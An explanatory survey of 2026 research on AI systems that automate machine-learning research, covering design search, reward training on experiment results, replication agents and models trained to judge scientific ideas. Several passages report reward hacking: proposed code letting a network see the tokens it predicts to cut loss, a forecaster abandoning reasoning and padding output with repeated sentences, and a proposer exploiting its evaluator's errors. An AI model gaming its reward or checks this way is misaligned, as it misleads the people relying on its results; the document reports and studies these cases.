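In *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026), language models produce both the ideas and the code, but a fixed rule decides which earlier design they should develop. The designs form a tree in which each new design is the child of the one it modifies. The system values a design by averaging the best few scores among that design and all its descendants.

Suppose the rule averages the best fifth of a family's scores. A family of ten with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and eight of 0.3 has a value of 0.85, while a family with ten scores of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. Averaging all ten scores would rank the second family higher, 0.5 to 0.41. Before each proposal, the system starts at the root of the tree and follows the branch with the highest value until it reaches a design that has room for another child. Because it starts from the root each time, it can return to a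 branch it had passed over if new designs in the current favourite score poorly.

The team compared this rule with three alternatives on CIFAR-10, running each method three times with 100 designs per run. EvoTreeNAD's mean accuracy was 97.25%, compared with 96.71% for repeated independent designs, 96.77% for always continuing from the best new child, and 96.32% for valuing a family by all its members. All three EvoTreeNAD runs beat all nine runs of the alternatives. If the methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 220 chance of EvoTreeNAD taking the top three places.

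This is one of the cleaner tests in the field because it includes plain repeated sampling from the same model. Under the two weaker rules, the model also saw the history of the design it was modifying, but it did about as well as when it started afresh each time, or worse. So the history helped little until the system had a good way to choose which history to show. That choice required a kind of research judgement, knowing which line of work to continue, which here came from a simple calculation.

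### What private notes can add

The only other way an unchanged model could acquire judgement is through notes, which the 2026 linear-attention project tested directly. Liu, An and colleagues gave 16 GPT-6 Astra agents different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Every agent could read the shared record of proposals and results, and each kept private notes on its own earlier reasoning. Agents took turns according to a formula that combined recent success with a bonus for those that had had fewer turns.

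The team ran 80 rounds, which produced 63 trained networks of about 150 million parameters. It gave less training text to designs that needed more computing, so a design could not win simply by using more computing. The score was the average improvement over GDN2, a successor to Gated DeltaNet, in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval, with each improvement scaled by how much the measure usually varied.

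The full team's best design scored 1.04. With the same number of rounds, the best score was 0.56 when the agents lost their private notes after each round, 0.54 when they had no special backgrounds and 0.76 when they simply took turns. These three versions each trained slightly more networks than the full team, between 65 and 68, so the full team's higher score did not come from more attempts. But each version ran only once, and EvoTreeNAD's results show how much runs of the same method can differ.

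One agent changed the order in which the network updated two parts of its memory, which improved its predictions of text but made reasoning and retrieval worse. Another agent considered which part should correct for an error first and reversed the order, which produced the best design of the run. This is a good example of interpreting an experiment, and a search that discarded every unsuccessful design could not have done it.

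Lucky selection may also have inflated this result. On the quick retrieval test used during the search, the winning design scored 50.00% against GDN2's 28.91%, but on the full test it scored only 29.76% against 25.79%. The two tests have different formats, which may explain part of the difference. When the team trained the design at 1.3 billion parameters, it beat GDN2 in every category, including common-sense reasoning, where it scored 54.53% against 52.65%.

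The model's weights were the same in every version, so if the advantage of keeping private notes holds up in repeated runs, it must have come from the notes. GPT-6 Astra would start another search without that experience unless someone gave it the notes.

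## Language models trained on the results of their own experiments

Reward training could store this kind of experience in a model's weights, so that the model would propose better ideas in its next search. In January 2026 a team at Stanford University tried this on two real problems in language-model research. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turned a model's ideas into code, ran the experiments and used the results as rewards. Training raised the average score of the model's ideas, but its best ideas got no better, and in one of the two settings the model ended up suggesting the same two changes almost every time.

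### The automated executor

The proposer writes only a short description of an idea, with a summary of the code changes it needs. Another language model reads the description along with the existing code and drafts ten sets of changes in parallel. If a draft doesn't fit the existing code, the model receives the error message and can revise it up to twice. The system takes the first draft that fits, finds free processors, runs the experiment and records the score.

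In one of the two problems, pre-training, the proposer tries to improve a program that trains a small language model on web text. The program is adapted from the NanoGPT speedrun. Each experiment runs for 25 minutes on eight H100 processors, and the reward is 1 divided by the final loss. The original program reaches a loss of 3.255, which would give a reward of 0.307.

In the other problem, post-training, the proposer tries to improve the reward-training algorithm that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The reward is the highest accuracy the small model reaches on validation problems within a fixed time, and the original algorithm reaches 48.0%. On both research problems, the proposer may suggest anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture, and an idea that fails to run earns zero.

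Si and colleagues encountered reward hacking while they were still building the system. Several ideas changed the network so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which lowered the loss without improving the network. The researchers then had the network predict one token at a time in the final test, so that it could not see later tokens.

### Search with unchanged models

The team first used the executor for evolutionary search, without changing the models' weights. In each round, the model combined ideas that had beaten the original program and suggested new ones that differed from a sample of its earlier attempts. Within ten rounds, the best accuracy in mathematics rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem had reached 68.8%. In pre-training, the search cut the time to reach the speedrun's target loss from 35.9 minutes to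 19.7, although the human record was already below 2.1 minutes.

Si and colleagues also ran an equal-budget test in pre-training. When GPT-5 proposed the ideas, search found better ones than the same number of independent suggestions, so seeing earlier results helped. But the ideas from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ones over more rounds. Sonnet's winning result in mathematics came in the second round, when it found that a simpler training objective worked better and tuned the settings around it.

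### A better average and fewer kinds of idea

The team used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, for reward training. Each update compared 256 post-training ideas or 128 pre-training ideas. Testing one group of pre-training ideas could occupy 1,024 processors at once, and the 68 pre-training rounds would have used up to 29,000 GPU-hours on about 8,700 ideas.

The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 in pre-training and from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in post-training. The best reward in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

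Even the improved averages were lower than the rewards for leaving the original programs unchanged (0.307 and 0.480), partly because failed ideas counted as zero. The average could therefore rise without the ideas getting any better. If every pre-training idea that ran did exactly as well as the original program, increasing the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would raise the average from 0.194 to 0.246. The model may have learned mainly to suggest changes that the coding model could carry out.

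The model's reasoning quickly became shorter during training, which fits this explanation. Ideas that followed long reasoning were less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated. Si and colleagues note that reward training in mathematics usually makes reasoning longer.

The pre-training ideas also became much less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round either replaced the network's normalisation method with a similar one or averaged the network's weights over recent training steps. By the end, 119 of the 128 did. Averaging the weights is sensible, and all three of the models used for search included it in their best pre-training recipes. So the model may well have learned something true about the problem, but it then used nearly all its experiments on what it had already learned. This is a clear case of mode collapse, and it resembles the loss of rare solutions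 in the pass@k dispute.

The team tried three remedies in post-training. Showing the model earlier ideas and their results made no clear difference. A bonus for longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for repeating the previous round's ideas kept the ideas varied, and their scores improved about as much as they did without the penalty. The team ended these trials early, so the results are weak evidence against such remedies.

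The experiment can't show whether search is better than reward training, because the searches used much stronger models. It also put little pressure on the model to learn general judgement. Every attempt within a run answered the same prompt, so the model could raise its score by learning which answers suited that prompt. The team did not test the trained model on a different research problem.

### Why training on the average favours safe ideas

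A simple example shows how the average can rise while the best result stays the same. Suppose a safe idea always gains 1, while a bold idea gains 10 in 5% of trials and nothing in the rest. The safe idea has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. But the expected best result from n bold trials is

10 × (1 − 0.95^n)

With 50 trials this is about 9.2, while the best of 50 safe trials is still 1. The bold idea is better for anyone who can run at least three trials and needs only one good result.

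The usual training algorithm further discourages bold ideas. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four safe ideas and four bold ones. All four bold ideas fail in 81% of such groups, and each safe idea then gets an advantage of +1 and each bold one −1. When one bold idea succeeds, it gets +2.6 but the three failures get about −0.6 each, so the bold ideas average only +0.24. A large success also increases the standard deviation in the advantage formula, which limits the credit it can receive. Over many groups, the model learns to stop proposing bold ideas.

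The average is sometimes the right target. With only one or two trials, as may be the case for the largest training runs, the safe idea is the better choice. Training on the average would also favour bold ideas if the model could tell which ones were promising. If the bold ideas it chose succeeded 15% of the time, they would gain 1.5 on average and beat the safe idea. But a model may give up on bold ideas before it has seen enough successes to learn what they have in common.

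### Training for the best result

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed what the training rewards. Their method trains a model on a single problem while it is trying to solve that problem, and the goal is one excellent solution. Instead of the average reward, the training maximises

log E[e^(βR)]

R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β sets how much extra weight large rewards get. When β is close to zero, the formula ranks ideas by their average reward. As β grows, the best result counts for more. In the example, with β = 1, the safe idea scores 1 and the bold one scores log(0.05 × e^10 + 0.95) ≈ 7.0. The bold idea scores higher once β is above about 0.14. A large β can make early training unstable, while a small one leaves almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny, so the method adjusts β during training.

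The model also builds on its earlier solutions. A formula much like the one in AlphaGo Zero's search determines which solution to develop next, but it uses the best score reached from each solution instead of the average.

The team applied the method to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with 50 updates of 512 attempts each, which cost about $500 per problem. The method beat the best results known in January 2026 on several problems. Its program for a matrix calculation ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a programming contest. It also improved a bound in a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876 (lower is better). But 25,600 independent attempts by the unchanged model achieved more than a third of that improvement, reaching 0.380906. The method did not beat the existing best results on another mathematical inequality or in a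 second programming contest.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the matrix problem with some parts of the method changed or removed, to find out what each part contributed. The table shows the running time, in microseconds, of the best program from each version. All versions had the same number of attempts.

| Training | Building on earlier solutions | Starting afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |
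| For the average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| For the best result | 1,203 | 5,274 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference, and it doesn't require changing the model's weights. Training for the average reward added almost nothing. Training for the best result cut the running time by another 42%, but only when the model could build on earlier solutions. With a fixed β the best time was 1,484, so adjusting it automatically also helped. These appear to be single runs on one problem, and a lucky find early on can help the rest of a run, so the small differences mean little.

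### Whether anything carries over

The matrix result is good evidence that the model learned a search shortcut from training, since it found a much faster program with the same number of attempts. But the shortcut may work only on that problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to solve each problem, not to make the model better at others, and they did not try a trained model on a second problem.

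Some of the solutions transferred. During training, the team timed the matrix programs only on H100 processors, but the best ones also beat the human entries on three other types of processor. A program that removes noise from measurements of gene activity was developed on pancreas cells and also worked on two other collections of cells. In both cases, a finished program transferred, rather than skill at searching.

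Training on one problem can help with others, at least in mathematics. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on a single problem improved on the other problems in the same collection. The equivalent test here would give the trained model and the original one a new programming problem and the same number of attempts, and would cost only about $500 a run.

Lin and colleagues found an improvement on held-out problems, which suggests that training on the average reward doesn't have to end as it did for Si's team. Lin's proposer trained on many problems, and no single safe idea suits all of them, which may explain the difference. But the two projects also used different models and sources of reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

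### Fine-tuning a model on its own successful designs

A model can also learn from its experiments by imitating its own successes. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) tried this with a seven-billion-parameter coding model that designed small image classifiers. In each of 22 cycles, the model wrote networks as code, and a program trained each working network for a single pass through CIFAR-10. The researchers kept the networks that reached 40% accuracy and removed any whose code was nearly identical to earlier examples. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce the code of the new designs and of 849 architectures from an existing collection.

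Fine-tuning on the accepted designs differs from reward training in two ways. It makes those designs more likely but does not directly make the rejected ones less likely. It also reinforces a network with 41% accuracy as strongly as one with 60%, whereas reward training would reinforce the better one more.

| Cycle | Networks that ran (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) | New designs accepted |
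|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 28.1 | 47.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 37.7 | 55.5 | 18 |
| 18 | 59.1 | 51.0 | 64.0 | 38 |
| 22 | 41.8 | 49.5 | 57.6 | 30 |

The model's average design started below the 35–45% that simple human-designed networks reach under the same conditions, and ended above it. The best design improved by 10 points, compared with 21 for the average. Part of the best design's gain may be due to more attempts, because the researchers let the model write more networks per cycle from the eleventh cycle onwards. The share of networks that ran peaked at 74.5% in cycle 14, then fell to slightly below its starting level.

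The model produced 455 new designs over the 22 cycles, whereas the one at Stanford had settled on a couple. When Khalid and colleagues stopped removing near-copies from the training examples, the model produced only 220 distinct designs, with almost the same average accuracy. The filter for near-copies compares code rather than what the networks do, so some of the new designs may be old ones written differently.

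Another version of the experiment casts doubt on how much the model learned from its results. Across all cycles, the networks averaged 42.3% accuracy, about 14 points above the first cycle. When the researchers also accepted networks with less than 40% accuracy, the average was still 38.5%, about 10 points above the first cycle. So most of the improvement did not depend on selecting accurate designs. It probably came from practice at writing this type of network and from repeated exposure to the 849 existing architectures.

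Khalid and colleagues got similar results when they repeated all 22 cycles on each of two other image collections, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This shows that the procedure works on several tasks, but not that a model trained on one collection designs better networks for another. Accuracy after a single pass also favours networks that learn quickly, and Li and Talwalkar's comparison of short and long runs showed that early rankings can be misleading.

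### Faraday and the replication of papers

Training on scores such as loss and accuracy rewards only the final number. Inherent, an AI company founded by former DeepMind researchers, tried to reward good scientific practice as well. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) presents the company's agent Faraday, which learned by replicating published experiments. The researchers write that it has a "modicum of research taste". Aaron Rosenberg, a partner at Radical Ventures, which has invested in Inherent, describes Faraday as adding a layer of scientific judgement to existing coding agents.

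Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and hands much of the programming to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. In each task it receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce the figure. Most of the original experiments were too big to run within those limits, so Faraday has to decide how to shrink them while still testing what they were meant to test. The company made 242 training tasks from machine-learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and biology.

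No program can score such work automatically, so the rewards came from a language model acting as judge. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 first wrote a marking scheme without seeing the hidden figure. GPT-5.5 then examined the code, the results and the original figure, and scored the attempt on five points:

- how closely the new figure matched the original
- how well the results supported the paper's claim
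- whether the experiment tested what the paper described
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it had worked honestly

Later in training, the judge also estimated how much each step had contributed, so that good steps got more credit than bad ones. When the team went back to equal credit late in training, performance collapsed within about 50 updates. The judge gave the most credit to the early and middle steps of an attempt, where the agent tends to make its most important decisions.

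### Before and after training on replication

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with the untrained Qwen model, using the same tools and coding assistant. Training took the system from the lowest score among the agents they tested to the highest. On 60% of the test tasks, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Its lead was larger on the machine-learning tasks, where it beat both on 73%, but it had trained on those. The team also had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times in response to feedback, but this barely helped.

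The improvement on papers from other sciences is evidence of transfer, and some of Faraday's decisions look like experimental taste. In one task, a network meant to learn precise timing failed to train. The coding assistant started to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. In a task on predicting forces between atoms, Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each amount of training data and reported how much the results varied, while the best attempt by GPT-5.5 alone ran it only once at each amount. The team picked these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so they don't show how it usually behaves.

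The main weakness of the comparison is that the judge that scored the agents was the same kind that had trained Faraday. Over hundreds of updates, Faraday had learned what this judge scored highly, while Claude and GPT-5.5 had not. The team tested the judge against human experts on ten tasks. By the team's measure of agreement, the judge and an expert would put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with about 65% for two experts and 50% by chance. The team chose these tasks because two versions of the judge disagreed on them, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks.

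In another study, experts compared attempts by the three agents without knowing which agent had made each one. They ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, where chance would give about 14. But the team used only attempts that the judge had placed far ahead of the others. The result confirms that many of Faraday's biggest wins were real. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

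The company also tried eight larger experiments, each with up to eight hours and eight powerful processors. Faraday outscored Claude on five. If the two were equally good, Faraday would do at least this well about 36% of the time.

### What replication leaves untested

Even with a figure missing, a paper gives Faraday the question, the method and usually the answer. Faraday therefore gets practice at filling in missing details, designing a smaller version of an experiment and noticing when a result can't be trusted. It doesn't have to decide whether the question is worth an hour of work, or whether another experiment would answer it better.

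Replication also gives an agent little practice at giving up on an idea. The company chose well-known papers whose findings are likely to be correct, and one of the five scores depends on how well the agent's results support the paper's claim. The agent therefore has little to gain from concluding that the claim is wrong. But most ideas in new research fail, and a good researcher has to recognise this early. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection of papers would need judges that can recognise when a finding doesn't replicate.

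The team also tested Faraday on tasks closer to original work. Claude Opus 4.8 invented 20 variations on experiments from ten papers, changing either the dataset or the claim, so there was no published result to reproduce. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. This suggests that Faraday's skill does not depend on having a known result to reproduce. But half of the papers came from Faraday's training set, Claude had chosen the questions, and the team had not checked the judge against human experts on such tasks.

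Falck and colleagues argue that replication is a step towards original research, because many people begin their careers by reproducing existing results. The argument is reasonable, but students also learn which questions matter by watching their colleagues choose problems and by seeing some of their own choices fail. According to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI*, Inherent's larger aim is AI that can choose questions, but in the plan the article describes, humans still supply the judgement and taste while agents explore hypotheses. To test whether replication teaches any judgement or taste, Inherent could give Faraday and the untrained Qwen model the same unsolved problem, with no paper to follow, and compare the experiments they choose.

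## Scientific Judge and other models trained to predict which ideas succeed

Training an evaluator on past research and using it to score new ideas costs less than running every proposed experiment. AlphaGo Zero also had a learned evaluator, but DeepMind kept retraining it on new games with known winners. An evaluator trained on published research usually isn't corrected this way when it scores ideas that nobody has tried.

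### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the measure of success. From 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024, they paired papers in the same subfield that appeared at about the same time. They kept a pair if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. For example, a pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 80 does not, because the lead is only 20%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

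Scientific Judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. During training, it makes eight attempts at each pair and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. This is the same kind of reward training used for mathematics, but it trains an evaluator and uses past citations to determine the correct answer.

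The team showed the model each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps, training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. Scientific Judge's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, with 87.5% against 83.5%. The largest gain, from 5.3% to 61.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, partly reflects greater consistency, because a model that scores far below 25% is mostly giving contradictory answers when the order changes.

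Tong and colleagues then tested the 30-billion-parameter Judge on later papers and other measures of impact. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Citations, papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6 | 81.4 |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
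| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

The papers from the end of 2025 are the most convincing test, because they appeared after the original Qwen model was released and so can't have been in its training data. The ICLR test is easier than it looks, because the team drew the papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions. The gain in biology is only nine pairs.

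To test transfer between fields, the team trained another version on computer science alone. Its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, so some of what the Judge learns about papers in one field evidently applies to others. The gain was less than half of that from training on all fields, which may partly be because this version had about a tenth as much training data.

### Fashion and fame

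A modest paper on a popular topic has many potential readers who could cite it, while an important paper on a neglected topic may wait years for citations. Matching papers by subfield and date removes only part of this advantage, because topics within a subfield also differ in popularity. Counting citations soon after publication makes the problem worse. For the papers from the end of 2025, Tong and colleagues counted citations seven to eleven months after publication, which measures immediate interest much better than lasting value. They acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first.

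The Judge is less able to rely on fame, because its input leaves out the authors' names, although a title or writing style might still reveal a well-known group. To check for effects of reputation and topic, the team tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor, and on 245 pairs covering closely similar topics. Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across both sets and two sizes of Judge, so neither the authors' reputation nor the broad topic can explain the whole gain. But papers are also cited because they offer a convenient tool or fit a current trend, and these controls can't separate such reasons from scientific merit.

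*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes training models on which journals accepted a paper and how highly those journals rank instead, which avoids the wait for citations. But this also teaches the model the preferences of editors and referees, who have their own fashions.

### Scientific Thinker and its assessors

The team trained Scientific Thinker to propose research ideas, using the Judge's verdicts as the reward. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. For each of 4,000 papers, it writes eight follow-ups, and a four-billion-parameter Judge compares all 28 pairs. An idea's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so an idea that beats five earns 0.71. The average reward in each group is always one half, so the rewards depend on which ideas the Judge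 prefers, not on whether any of them is good.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu et al.), one of the seed papers, studies how far reward training can extend a model's reasoning. From it, the Thinker generated a proposal for a training bonus that rewards promising attempts unlike what the original model would usually write. The proposal is sensible, but exploration bonuses are a familiar technique in reinforcement learning.

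GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compared the Thinker's ideas with the untrained model's and voted on which would attract more citations, but nobody carried out the ideas. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of 200 comparisons, and 83.0% when the seed papers were published after the training period. Its average win rate against ideas from the three voting models rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after.

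A control experiment makes these results less impressive. The team trained another Thinker with an ordinary Qwen model as the judge, one not trained on citations, and it won 73.0% of the comparisons. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement over an even split therefore came from learning to produce ideas that a language model rates highly. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points. When the three voters compared real papers, they picked the more cited one 84.4% of the time. But that check used abstracts of finished work, and an invented abstract can claim any result.

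### Predicting measured results

Training an evaluator on benchmark scores instead of citations teaches it to predict how well a method works rather than whether other researchers will take it up. Its predictions don't show whether the benchmark was worth improving, but they are much less affected by research fashions.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that had been compared in a single paper and tested whether models could predict which method won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the answers to 6,000 pairs and combined it with an agent that searched earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%. The search helped the model without fine-tuning only when it summarised whole papers. When it used only abstracts, accuracy fell from 42.0% with no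 search to 38.8%, because the abstracts biased the model towards older ideas.

The fine-tuned model answers without giving reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained it to reason before answering, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, accuracy was only 48%. They suspect that the model, which was guessing at close to chance, had often reached those correct answers through unsound arguments.

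Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 difficult pairs. Five of them considered each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best-scoring expert on each topic after the fact would have given 60%. With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is very uncertain. The experts' poor score suggests that experience gives people little ability to predict from a description which of two closely matched methods will work better.

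Untrained models can forecast to some extent, but having proposed an experiment doesn't seem to help them forecast it. In Kanke's tests, agents' forecasts for their own experiments were better than a base rate but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the plan.

### Leaked answers

A model may predict published results correctly only because they were in its training data. Wen and colleagues therefore required at least one method in each test pair to date from after GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off, and they let their agent retrieve only papers from before the cut-off. They also told the model that wrote the descriptions to leave out all results.

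Papers usually report that the new method beat the old ones, so a model could also do well by always choosing whichever looks newer. But the team found that accuracy was about as high on pairs where the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference. A language model then suggested hundreds of other superficial patterns, and the team tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a pattern pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it did not, so these patterns probably helped the model but can't account for most of its skill.

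The cleanest test uses unpublished work. An earlier study paid researchers to carry out new ideas, which took an average of 103 hours each, and 33 of the ideas did clearly better or clearly worse than an existing method. The system predicted 21 of these 33 results correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards to test whether models could predict which of two ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. The researchers held back 869 of 11,488 pairs for testing. A Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on the answers alone, reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

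No idea appeared in both training and test pairs, but the two sets came from the same leaderboards and the same years, so the model could have learned which kinds of method tend to win on each leaderboard. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results published from 2024 on, its accuracy dropped from 77% to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. Both scores are well above the 25% expected from random guessing, since the team again counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both orders. The model also scored 63.4% on the separate test set that Wen and colleagues had built, so some of what it learned transfers, but much less than the 77% suggests.

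### Reward hacking in a forecaster

Mule and colleagues also used reward training, hoping to get a model that could explain its forecasts. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, and the response's format could add or subtract up to one more point. Partway through training, the model stopped reasoning, but it could still earn the points for format and correct answers. The team then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, and the model began repeating three or four sentences before giving its answer.

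To fix this, they first fine-tuned the model on 170 pairs for which a paper explained why one method had beaten the other. After reward training, the model gave coherent arguments and was 71.4% accurate. The version trained without these explanations was 72.7% accurate, so the explanations made the output more readable but did not improve the forecasts. With a slightly different training algorithm, the model drifted towards superficial reasons, such as calling one idea more recent when neither description contained a date.

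That last version nevertheless transferred best. It scored 49.1% on the other fields and 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues, about three and four points higher, respectively, than the model fine-tuned on bare answers. This hints that reward training can teach a more general skill than imitation does. But another reward-trained version did slightly worse than the fine-tuned model on the Wen test set, so the advantage may depend on details of the algorithm.

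### Training a proposer on a learned judge

Training a proposer on an evaluator's scores pushes it toward whatever the evaluator rates highly, including ideas the evaluator overrates. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one kind of idea that makes up 1 in 200 ordinary proposals. This flaw would barely affect its test accuracy, but a proposer that learned to write only that kind of idea would get a high reward every time.

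Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed *TIGER* around this danger. It learns the preferences of one researcher at a time. Two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models rated the same ideas. For each of the five raters, the team trained an evaluator to predict that rater's ratings, then used the evaluator's scores to train a small model to propose ideas.

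Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before it reaches the evaluator, so that persuasive wording doesn't raise its score. A separate quality judge subtracts points for invented claims, repackaged work, impractical plans, unimportant questions and muddled arguments. The system also penalises long answers.

These precautions mattered a great deal for the proposer trained on the preferences of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language models. The team trained a version without the quality judge, so that its reward came almost entirely from Terra's predicted preferences. Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons, which is strong evidence that the version without the judge had exploited errors in the evaluator that predicted those preferences. Removing the evaluator and keeping the quality checks did less damage, with the full system winning 51 of 76 comparisons,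 so general standards of quality contributed more than personal taste.

The two doctoral researchers compared ideas from their own proposers with ideas from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. One preferred TIGER in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. The combined total is 36 of 60, and choosing at random would give a total at least that high about 8% of the time.

The evaluators themselves are better evidence of personal taste, and they give reason for caution about using language models as stand-ins for people. On new pairs of ideas, the evaluator trained on the first researcher's ratings agreed with that researcher 76.6% of the time, and the second researcher's evaluator did so 74.7% of the time. The second researcher's own evaluator agreed with the second researcher on 80.0% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for the first researcher's evaluator. Evaluators trained on the language models' ratings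 did much worse, agreeing with the two people on between 45.8% and 67.1% of pairs. The comparison is complicated by the fact that these evaluators also received literature reviews, which the human-trained ones did not. Still, the two people's tastes were clearly closer to each other than to the models' tastes.

### How stable the verdicts of language models are

The assessment of Scientific Thinker relied entirely on language models' opinions. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows how much such opinions can depend on the wording of the question. The researchers asked six models which of two ideas was more novel. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, the novel ideas came from 154 highly rated conference papers whose reviewers had praised their originality. The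 less novel ones came from rejected papers or from a language model given only a research area and an instruction to be original.

One version of the question told the model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the team left this out and asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 points, and it changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. At least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so the changes show that the model made errors even if the team's labels were incorrect.

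The usual remedies did little. Showing the models related papers raised accuracy for only some of them, by at most 16 points. It could also mislead them, as when one model correctly called an idea novel but then saw each ingredient in a separate paper and dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. Reducing reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most seven points and sometimes raised it. Two systems built specifically to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

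Sternlicht and colleagues also used the models to compare two idea generators, much as Tong's team did. Changing the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 points. The models were judging novelty rather than future citations, and the three-model vote that Tong's team used may be steadier. Still, the 8.5 points that citation training added to the Thinker's win rate look small compared with a 29-point change.

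*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also compared automated judges with 25,139 expert ratings and found that they agreed only weakly. Language models often gave nearly identical, middling scores, and they rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. Part of the problem may be how models turn the information they hold internally into a judgement. The method in *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reads a model's internal activity while it reasons and feeds the result into its final answer. It improved novelty judgements by an average of 22.3% over strong alternatives.

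### Whether agreement with a community is taste

Tong's team defends its use of citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. If he is right, a model with taste should propose the kind of work that good researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models that had not been specially trained for the task. The models searched literature published through 2025 in four areas of AI and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and Xu's team compared with papers from 2026.

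For each proposal and paper, a language model summarised the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Another model checked which parts matched, and rarer matches counted for more. New papers seldom match one another closely, so the team used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The proposals reached about 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, they stayed far below the human level.

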